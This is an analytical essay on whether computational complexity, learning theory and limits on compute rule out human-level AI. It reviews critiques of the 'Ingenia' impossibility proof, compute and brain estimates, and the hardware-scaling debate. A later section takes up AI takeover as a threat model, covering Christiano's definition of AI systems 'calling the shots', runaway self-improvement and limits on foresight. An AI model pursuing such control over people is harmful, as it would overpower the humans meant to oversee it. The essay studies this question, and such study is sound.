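In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof fails. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published a version of his reply in 2026. His main objection is that the proof uses $\mathcal{D}$ for two different distributions. In the description of Ingenia's task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is the distribution from any given instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people.

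A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless at Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction. The reduction does work if the method has to succeed "regardless of the distribution", as the paper's appendix requires. But AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning every pattern that a computer can efficiently generate examples of. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns are too hard to learn, but this does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

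Guerzhoy replaces human-like AI in the proof with the task of classifying photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. No step of the proof would have to change, so it would equally show that learning this task is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones, which a computer can do by averaging the brightness of the pixels. The step from the mathematics to the conclusion must therefore be flawed.

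The mistake is like calling a particular set of conditions hard to satisfy because 3-SAT is NP-hard. If each condition involves only two variables, the problem is tractable, because when one variable in a condition is false, the other has to be true. Each choice then forces a chain of others, and the computer soon finds a solution or a contradiction. Human behaviour might likewise belong to an easy part of a hard class, since it has strong regularities. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow grammar, and a person who fills a kettle usually switches it on.

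Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the result a lower bound, so the real task can only be harder. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways, for example by removing errors from the data, but harder in another, by requiring the method to cope with distributions that no human would produce. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of learning from people.

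This refutes the proof but not its conclusion, because Guerzhoy does not show that human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right to object when companies present human-level AI as a certainty, and Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved it to be inevitable. But engineers can succeed without a guarantee, as users of SAT solvers routinely do.

### No free lunch

The intuition behind the Ingenia Theorem is sound for a world without regularities. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. Suppose the tea robot wants to predict whether visitors will accept tea from three facts about each visit: whether it is morning, whether it is cold and whether the visitor has just eaten. These facts give eight kinds of visit and $2^8 = 256$ possible rules for who accepts. After the robot has seen one visit of each of five kinds, eight rules still fit, one for each combination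 of answers for the other three kinds. If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, any method of prediction would be right half the time on the kinds it had not seen.

Now suppose the robot can assume that at most one of the three facts matters. Only eight rules remain: everyone accepts, nobody does, or the answer depends on one of the facts in one direction or the other. Any two of these rules give different answers for at least four kinds of visit, so the five observations identify the right rule, and the robot can predict the other three kinds perfectly. The assumption is an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. It makes the robot worse at learning most of the other 248 rules, but that does not matter if visitors do not follow them.

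The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists no-free-lunch theorems for learning and for optimisation. The optimisation theorems imply that no method of searching for the best of many options beats blind search when results are averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options. The survey also lists "free lunch" results for some continuous spaces, where some methods do have an overall advantage. Whether any method has such an advantage therefore depends on which problems the average includes.

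Practical learning methods have biases too. The network that succeeded on ImageNet looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, so what it learns about edges in one corner helps it elsewhere. This suits photographs but would not help if the pixels were scrambled. Guerzhoy argues that any repaired proof would have to deal with such biases, because a suitable bias may make learning feasible where a method without one would be hopeless. Guerzhoy does not claim that ignoring biases is the error in the original proof. Nobody knows whether today's networks have the right biases for everything people do, and engineers may never find them, but that does not prove that none exist.

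Children learn language and manners largely from examples, which is evidence that suitable biases exist for much of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution gave children a great deal to start with, but Ingenia is allowed to use any method, including one that starts with just as much.

### The Library of Turing

The argument can also be made about searching through programs. *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing") (Husfeldt, 2015) is the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt's review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI. Husfeldt imagines a library of every possible program of up to $10^{20}$ characters. He accepts that some program in it is far more intelligent than any human, but argues that nobody could find it by exhaustive search. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are $1.4 \times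 10^{42}$ programs just 20 characters long, several times the number of rows that Cherniak's computer could check in twenty billion years.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2015) agrees that blind search would be hopeless, and that this would settle the matter if the library had no structure. But if it had none, people couldn't write useful programs either. Changing one line of a program usually leaves it doing nearly the same thing as before, so programmers can improve it step by step. Häggström compares the assumption of no structure to William Dembski's no-free-lunch argument against Darwinian evolution. Dembski's argument assumes that the space of DNA sequences has no structure, but living things show that it has a lot of structure.

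Husfeldt is more careful than Dembski. He grants that evolution found a path of small improvements from very simple brains to human ones, but says we do not know how to recognise such a path or follow it efficiently. He considered machine learning an unlikely way to do so. That judgement looks worse now that machine learning has produced systems that hold conversations and prove theorems. Training a neural network also means following a path of small improvements, although nobody can be sure how far the path leads.

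Häggström also questions Husfeldt's remarks about emulating a brain in software. Bostrom had written that once engineers can emulate a tiny brain, emulating larger ones is a matter of scaling, and Husfeldt answered that scaling is the problem. Scaling is a problem, but Häggström sees no reason to expect a combinatorial explosion. The computation needed should grow roughly in proportion to the number of cells, or perhaps as a low power of that number. Brain emulation would also avoid AI-by-Learning, because engineers would copy a brain's mechanism instead of inferring a program from examples of behaviour.

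Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, takes the point about evolution further. The Earth is a physical system that produced animals capable of language. Anyone who thinks that no physical process could feasibly do this must accept either that P = NP or that our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ. This is a strong argument against intractability in principle, but weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Evolution took billions of years and a whole planet of organisms, and it did not learn from recordings of human behaviour.

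### Minds that no mathematics can describe

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a human-like program exists and argue that finding it takes too much computation. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that such a program is possible, so no amount of compute would help. In van Rooij's proof, Ingenia can draw examples from a fixed distribution, but Landgrebe and Smith say that for human language there is "no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

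Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But the brain is a complex system, and mathematics cannot provide such models for complex systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine as intelligent as a person in all areas, is therefore impossible, and so is anything more intelligent.

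Averages over time or space lose information about a complex system in this sense, and what the system does next depends on more than its last step or two. In a conversation, for example, a remark may refer to something from an hour or a year ago. Landgrebe and Smith add that approximate models fail because their results deviate exponentially from reality. According to the University at Buffalo, where Smith teaches, the two think it is impossible to engineer a machine with even the cognitive abilities of a crow.

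Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse what cannot be done now with what can never be done. They show at most that nobody can fully model complex systems with existing mathematics. To prove that nobody ever could, they would need an argument like Alan Turing's about the halting problem, which shows that the existence of a program that could predict whether any given program will eventually stop would lead to a contradiction. They instead cite leading physicists who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics could happen, and Rapaport responds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

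He also denies that AI needs a perfect model of the brain. An emulation works exactly as the original does, while a simulation only has to produce the same results, and a simulation is enough for most AI research. Human brains also vary widely, so there is no single one to copy, and a machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

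Models also have to leave things out to be useful. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who notes that a balloonist would gain nothing from a description of every atom of gas in the balloon. The details would only be a distraction, like the number of times the wheels turned in Dennett's story about the robots and the bomb. Rapaport compares the whole argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, which ignores the other ways to get there.

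Rapaport takes the claim about exponential deviation to mean that complete models of complex systems are in NP and therefore out of reach, but NP also contains every easy problem in P. Landgrebe and Smith's point is closer to the difficulty of weather forecasting, where small errors grow until the forecast is worthless. If errors double every day, making the initial errors a thousand times smaller extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. This limits long-range prediction by people as well as machines. But a machine can answer a question sensibly without predicting what someone's brain will be doing in a month, and it can keep correcting its model of the world with new observations.

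The distinction between closed and open domains is a stronger part of their case. Smith says machine learning can outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules, but that this does not mean it can discover the rules of every activity in an open environment. GPT-6 Astra has since discovered the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, but those games are closed domains, so this result does not refute Smith.

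In 2023 Rapaport thought that language models only appeared to understand, and that progress would need a combination of methods. He does not argue that human-level AI is close, but he notes that a machine that could not understand a pun might still "rule the world". A proof that perfect copies of human minds are impossible would therefore do little to rule out a takeover.

### What a sound proof would have to specify

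A repaired proof would first need a mathematical definition of the task. "Human-like" is a poor choice for an argument about takeover, because AI-by-Learning counts only behaviours that a person might display. A system that plays chess unlike any person would fail by that standard, however often it won. The definition would instead have to cover abilities such as persuading people or planning a campaign, and include the level of performance required.

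A proof would then have to show that typical examples of the task are hard to learn, which requires a precise description of how situations and behaviours are distributed. One possible approach is to find a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. With pen and paper, people can in principle carry out any algorithm, including a cipher, and nobody could learn to predict the output of a good cipher without the key. Guerzhoy replies that such cases may not be interesting, because other people cannot predict that output either, and this is no sign of low intelligence. He adds that the learning problem may become easy if the data include the person's working or if the algorithm is already available as computer code.

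The proof would also have to cover every learner that engineers might build, with whatever biases, tools and sources of feedback they give it. A theorem about learning from samples of human behaviour does not apply to systems like AlphaZero, which learned without such samples. A theorem that covered every physical process would have to account for how evolution and childhood produce intelligent people.

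Finally, such a proof would need to show how many bits long a situation has to be before learning becomes impractical, and NP-hardness does not establish this. A limit that began to matter only at a trillion bits would be compatible with machines that outperform people at everything people do. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, its builders will demonstrate it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

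## How much computing power there is and how fast it grows

No proof rules out every way of building a capable machine, so the claim that there is too little compute has to rest on three quantities: how many operations (single additions or multiplications) it takes to train a model, how many it takes to run one, and how many copies the world's chips can run at once.

### From a rack of chips to millions of copies

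A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in its network. When the model processes a token, each parameter it uses takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses *N* parameters per token needs about 2*N* operations, plus some for attention. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the program also has to calculate how to change each parameter, so training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations.

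Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token. Training a model of this kind on 15 trillion tokens would take

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. The highest estimate for any notable model is some 300 times larger. Our World in Data gives it as about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If 100,000 of them worked at 40% of that speed, they would need about nine months for so many operations.

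The formulas also show why a company that can train a model can run many copies of it. Training on *D* tokens takes as many operations as running the finished model on 3*D* tokens, here 45 trillion. One copy generating 35 tokens a second would take about 41,000 years to produce that many. If training took three months, the same chips could in principle run 160,000 copies at once. The real number differs because copies also have to process input and chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

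Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) allows for both. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, checked its calculation against tests of real hardware. It estimates that a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 can write about 400,000 tokens a second, if the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. That is enough to run about 11,400 copies of the model at 35 tokens a second each. By the end of 2025, customers had bought some 48,000 such racks, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The table shows how many copies these racks could run if they did nothing else.

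| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

An agent that works on a large project needs long inputs, so the last row is the most realistic for difficult work. At the rate in that row, a company with 1,000 racks could run about 300,000 copies. Each would write about 26 words a second, some forty times as fast as a typical typist. Kimi K2.6 is only about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 was in August 2025, and the same racks could run only a tenth as many copies of a model that needed ten times as much computation.

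Using 570 million computers instead of one would add only 29 true-or-false variables to an exhaustive search, because each variable doubles the number of combinations to check. But most work doesn't consist of one exhaustive search. Many copies of a model can work on separate problems or try different approaches to the same one, and existing chips can run enough copies to match the workforce of a large country. How much useful work they would do depends on the model's judgement.

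### Comparisons with the brain

We can also judge whether there is enough compute by comparing computers with brains. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started with the retina, because engineers understood its task fairly well. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gave Moravec an estimate of $10^{14}$ instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach that level in the 2020s, which was a good forecast of hardware.

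Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates the computing power needed by counting signals between brain cells. The brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections through which cells signal to one another. If each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of a signal, the total is between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second. After considering other methods as well, Carlsmith thought $10^{15}$ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that a requirement above $10^{21}$ was unlikely.

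Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power is too wide to support many conclusions by itself. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, or $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations a second. That would match two billion brains at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and 200,000 at the top.

Estimates of the brain's computing power based on counting signals between neurons may be too low, because much of a neuron's processing may take place in its branches before it sends a signal. The brain also stores information in the same connections that process it, while a chip has to fetch most of its data from separate memory. A computer that matched the brain's operations per second could therefore still be slower at the same task.

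These estimates may also be much too high, because a machine does not have to think the way a brain does. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, someone who spends a minute multiplying two large numbers on paper uses about $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, while a pocket calculator needs perhaps a few hundred. One copy of Kimi K2.6 writing 35 tokens a second performs about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and it does many language tasks well. However, it has no body to control and is worse than people at many things.

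Machines look less efficient when we compare how much computation learning takes. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in its first thirty years, while training GPT-6 Astra took nearly a thousand times as many by the estimate above. This comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, and GPT-6 Astra learned about far more subjects than any person does. But a gap this large suggests that better training methods could still save a lot of compute.

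### More chips, and more from each chip

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the first version of ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

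These figures count operations per second. Agents also depend on how quickly chips can fetch data from memory and exchange it with one another, so Epoch AI developed an index that also includes these speeds. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. The difference came largely from newer chips, and Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

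At 2.6-fold growth a year, capacity rises a hundredfold in less than five years. If Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power were a hundred times too low, any forecast based on it would be about five years too early, provided that growth continued at this rate.

Better methods also reduce the number of operations a task needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models and tests on one scale of ability and difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. It estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ next year and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ the year after.

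Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. He also reveals that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added in a post that many of the models used far fewer operations, as described in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

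The word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more, as one reader noted in the comments on backslashN's post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the disclosure is a reason not to treat any particular number of operations as a threshold that models must cross to become highly capable.

Efficiency gains weaken every argument from a fixed ceiling on compute, whether the ceiling comes from physics, the electricity supply or a treaty. A ceiling on the number of operations limits what a machine can achieve only if each task keeps needing the same number of operations. With sixfold gains each year, developers limited to $10^{26}$ operations could in two years train models that would take 36 times as many today. For this reason, backslashN also worries about treaties that monitor large groups of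 chips, since smaller, unmonitored groups may eventually be enough to train dangerous models.

Efficiency can't rise without limit, because every task requires a minimum number of operations. Nobody knows that minimum for human-level work. The brain does such work on about 20 watts, so the minimum is no greater than the number of operations living tissue can perform on that power, although silicon may need more energy to do the same.

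The sixfold figure is also uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. But they used at most $10^{19}$ operations per model, had no access to companies' secret methods, and studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

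The small size of their models may explain part of the gap, because some methods help much more in large training runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A design might save 10% at $10^{20}$ operations but make training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If many methods are like this, a low ceiling on compute would also reduce the benefit of new ideas.

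Researchers need compute to discover such methods too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If a company had ten times as much labour, including work by AI systems, but no more compute, its software would improve about 3.5 times as fast. With ten times as much of both, it would improve ten times as fast. A limit on compute would therefore slow the search for better methods but not stop it.

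### The physical case against continued growth

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the most detailed physical arguments against continued growth in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He knows the hardware well, and his research has helped people run large models with less precise numbers. His definition of AGI is demanding because it includes physical work as well as thinking.

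His argument begins with memory. To do anything useful, a computer has to bring pieces of information together and then combine them. Smaller transistors have made combining them very fast, but moving data still takes time and energy, and both increase with distance. A larger memory takes up more room, so on average its contents are further from the processor. Engineers call the delay caused by separating memory from processors the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

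According to Epoch AI's figures, the processors in a Blackwell rack can perform $7.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second with 4-bit numbers, while its memory can deliver $5.76 \times 10^{14}$ bytes a second. To keep the processors busy, a program has to perform 1,250 operations with each byte it fetches. But when a model writes a token for a single user, it performs only two operations with each parameter. Each parameter takes up half a byte, so the model performs four operations per byte and the processors are idle more than 99% of the time.

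Companies get round this by serving hundreds of users together, so that the rack fetches each parameter once for the whole group. The rack still has to fetch the keys and values from each user's conversation separately for every token. As in the pattern Dettmers describes, the next version of the rack can perform 50% more operations a second, but its memory delivers data no faster.

Dettmers also argues that chip designers have already made their best improvements. In his view, the performance of graphics processors (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) relative to their cost peaked around 2018. Since then, most gains have come from one-time changes, such as adding circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory and less precise arithmetic. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, and moving to 4 bits doubles it again, but few bits remain to cut after that.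 He thinks transformers are also close to the best design that physics allows, so a new kind of network would not bring a large gain.

Finally, Dettmers argues that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. If each extra point on a test takes ten times as much compute, five extra points take 100,000 times as much. While chips improved exponentially, companies could pay for this with slowly growing budgets. Once chips stop improving, budgets have to grow exponentially, which no company can keep up for long. Dettmers expected better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centres to allow one or perhaps two more years of scaling, after which further improvement would become physically infeasible.

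Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* supports part of this argument. It finds little or no room for even less precise arithmetic, since common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. But it also finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and that Blackwell chips continue the trend. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's leading chip of 2016 and performed 17 times as many operations per dollar. Many of these gains can be made only once. Dettmers is right that each such gain runs out, but designers have so far found new ones, and he cannot show that none are left.

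### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Dettmers in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is also a vice president at Together AI, a company that sells computing services for AI, and works on making chips run models faster. The two later debated the question in the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

Fu accepts that hardware has limits but argues that developers are far from reaching them. Even the best training runs often use only about 20% of what their chips can do, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Research POV*. Raising this to 40% would double the useful compute without adding chips. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) says Fu expects the next tenfold improvement in performance to come from designing software and hardware together.

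Fu also points out that models lag behind chips. Developers have to install new chips, learn to use them well and spend months on training, so the models available at any time reflect what older hardware could do. This fits Epoch AI's finding that, for leading chips since 2017, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Even if chips had stopped improving in December 2025, models would have continued to benefit from recent ones for some time.

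This is a good answer to the claim that scaling is about to end, but a weaker one to the claim that it must end eventually. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, and no program reaches 100%. At the current rate, growth in chip sales would provide the same gain in less than two years. Memory movement, which Dettmers emphasises, is one reason so much of the capacity goes unused. Epoch AI estimated from test results published by the research firm SemiAnalysis that programs running models achieve about 65% of the chips' stated speed for arithmetic but only 30% for moving data. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, although the 30% figure includes delays in communication between chips that programmers may not be able to avoid.

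### A year after the forecast

By December 2026, the shorter version of Dettmers's forecast had failed. Sales of computing capacity were still doubling every nine months. Capacity for agents had grown faster than raw computing power because newer systems were better at handling data, which was expected to be the bottleneck. Google's specialised AI chips are also increasing in both number and power. Broadcom, which helps to make them, shipped about 65% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of the chips it shipped doubled.

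Progress in AI models did not slow down either. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly because of reasoning models. In the following months, AI systems proved long-standing conjectures and learned to play the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The longer version of the forecast runs until the end of 2027, so it could still prove right about hardware. But Kaplan's disclosure undermines the inference that AI progress will stall if hardware does. If better algorithms contributed most of the recent gains, and many leading models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, then a halt in chip improvement would remove only one source of progress. Dettmers could answer that improving algorithms will also require exponentially more resources, which may be true, but the evidence from 2026 does not yet show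 it.

### Power, memory and money

Electricity, factories and finance limit the growth of computing power long before the ultimate physical limits on computers matter. A single AI chip uses about 1,000 watts. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but if computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, power demand still rises about 1.9-fold (2.6/1.4).

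If data centres started at 30 gigawatts, they would need about 190 after three years of such growth, more than a third of average electricity use in the United States. After ten years they would need about four times as much electricity as the world now generates. Growth therefore has to slow within a decade unless chip efficiency improves much faster, but it could continue at the present rate for a few more years if companies build enough power plants.

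The computing capacity of the largest single data centre is growing even faster than the total. It has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee now has the most capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has only 7% as much. Chinese developers therefore face much tighter limits.

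Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data quickly and comes almost entirely from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in a 25-year career. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. These designers therefore can't get much more by outbidding other industries and have to wait for new factories.

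One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. To print the smallest circuits, TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A war or a serious accident could therefore suddenly interrupt the growth of computing power, a risk that a smooth trend line does not show.

Demand is also growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens people want from models was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It expected higher prices for the largest models and more use of small ones. The price of a given level of performance has still fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, according to Epoch AI.

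Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of chips. The compute used to train the largest language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. If this continued while the world's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest training run's share of that capacity would double every year. GPT-6 Astra's training would have occupied 20 million H100s for a day and a half at 40% of their speed. After eight more years of this growth, a single run would need all the world's AI chips for nearly a year. Developers can increase their share of the world's capacity for a while, since OpenAI has only 10–15% of it, but eventually their training runs can grow no faster than the total supply.

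Money may run short before then. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching \$1 trillion a year. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash coming in from their businesses in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can borrow, and AI revenue is growing quickly, but spending can't double every year for long. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at their usual rate, the capacity added each year would rise by about 32% a year instead of 150%. Efficiency would also keep improving, though probably more slowly, because researchers would have less compute for testing new ideas.

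## Whether limits on search imply limits on power

Even if growth in compute slows, the argument against a takeover must still show that because machines cannot search everything, they cannot take control. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI systems act in people's interests, defined taking control in a Toronto lecture in November 2026, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Takeover therefore depends on relative strength, and a defender of the argument has to show that limits on search would keep machines from becoming much stronger than people and their institutions.

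### Improvements that get harder

Many fears of a takeover involve a runaway in which AI systems design ever better successors. Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that each improvement would be harder than the last, as in computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet nobody solves the exact equations for more than a few electrons. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons, and on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each can be in 1,000 places, so an exact description needs $1000^{28}$, or $10^{84}$, numbers. Chemists use approximations instead, and even the fastest take four times as much work when the system doubles.

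If designing intelligence is like this, each gain is smaller than the last, and in Naam's model the levels 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on never pass 4. They follow from the rule

$$I_{n+1} = 2\sqrt{I_n},$$

where $I_n$ is the intelligence of generation *n* and the original team has an intelligence of 1.

The rule assumes that every generation has the same hardware. Suppose instead that the hardware doubles with each generation after the first successor, and that the design work a generation can do is proportional to its intelligence times its hardware. The levels after 2 are then 2.8, 4.8, 8.7 and 16.7, and intelligence soon nearly doubles with each generation too. Naam's model rules out a runaway on fixed hardware, but with growing hardware it allows steady growth with no ceiling.

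Naam's best real example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This loop produced impressive progress, but each doubling took roughly the same time. Naam adds that the first AI to surpass a human would be no match for all the people and computers that built it. That is plausible for a single AI, but a company that can train one can usually run thousands of copies.

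Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives evidence from other fields that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so chip designers kept up their pace only by spending far more. A single bottleneck can also limit overall improvement. For example, eliminating nine-tenths of a program's running time would make it only ten times faster.

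Thorstad argues against the idea that a long period of accelerating growth will leave machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. There is good evidence against that idea. But Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and nobody knows whether a takeover would require a larger advance.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* makes a similar point with arithmetic. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, intelligence never more than doubles. Walsh also doubts that extra speed is enough, since a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. Yet in the same paper, from 2016, Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. The paper argues only that such an AI would not improve itself exponentially.

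Benthall looks at prediction as the possible obstacle, since most kinds of planning depend on it. *Don't Fear the Reaper* says a system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Rewriting its own code can improve only the accuracy and speed of its calculations, and only until the calculations are perfect and the hardware is running at full speed. Better assumptions and data have to come from contact with the world. This argument is sound for a program that gets no new data or hardware, but AI companies keep giving their systems both. Benthall lists the difficulty of getting data as unknown because it depends on the system's surroundings.

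Benthall also shows that if the difficulty of further improvement rose in proportion to intelligence, growth in intelligence would approach a constant rate rather than explode. People would have more time to prepare, but intelligence would still eventually pass any fixed level.

### How far ahead anyone can see

A very intelligent machine might still be unable to see much further ahead than people can. A conference paper, *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), argues that the main purpose of intelligence is to predict the future and plan for it, and that even an enormous increase in knowledge extends foresight only slightly. Its main example is an object whose position each second depends on its position a second earlier:

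$$x_t = x_{t-1}^2 - 1.9.$$

An object that starts at 0.5 metres moves to −1.65, then 0.82, then −1.22, and never settles into a repeating pattern.

The rule contains no randomness, but it is chaotic, which means that tiny errors in the starting position grow until they ruin the forecast. If a forecaster's estimate of *x* is wrong by a small amount *e*, the next estimate is

$$(x + e)^2 - 1.9 = (x^2 - 1.9) + 2xe + e^2.$$

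The last term is negligible while *e* is tiny, so each step multiplies the error by 2*x*. The size of this factor is 3.3 when the object is at −1.65 and close to zero when it is near the centre. Over many steps it averages about 1.74, so after *n* steps the error is roughly $1.74^n e$. The forecast fails when the error reaches some limit *E*, which happens after

$$n = \frac{\log(E/e)}{\log 1.74}$$

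steps. Measuring the starting position *k* times more precisely therefore adds log *k* / log 1.74 steps. For a millionfold improvement, that is 25.

The paper's experiment gives the same result. With an initial error of one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, the forecast held for 49 steps. With an error a million times smaller, it held for 74. Even with an error the size of the Planck length, which the paper treats as the limit of any possible measurement, the forecast would last only about three times as long as the first. Exhaustive search follows the same kind of formula, in which a faster computer multiplies the number of paths searched but only adds to the depth.

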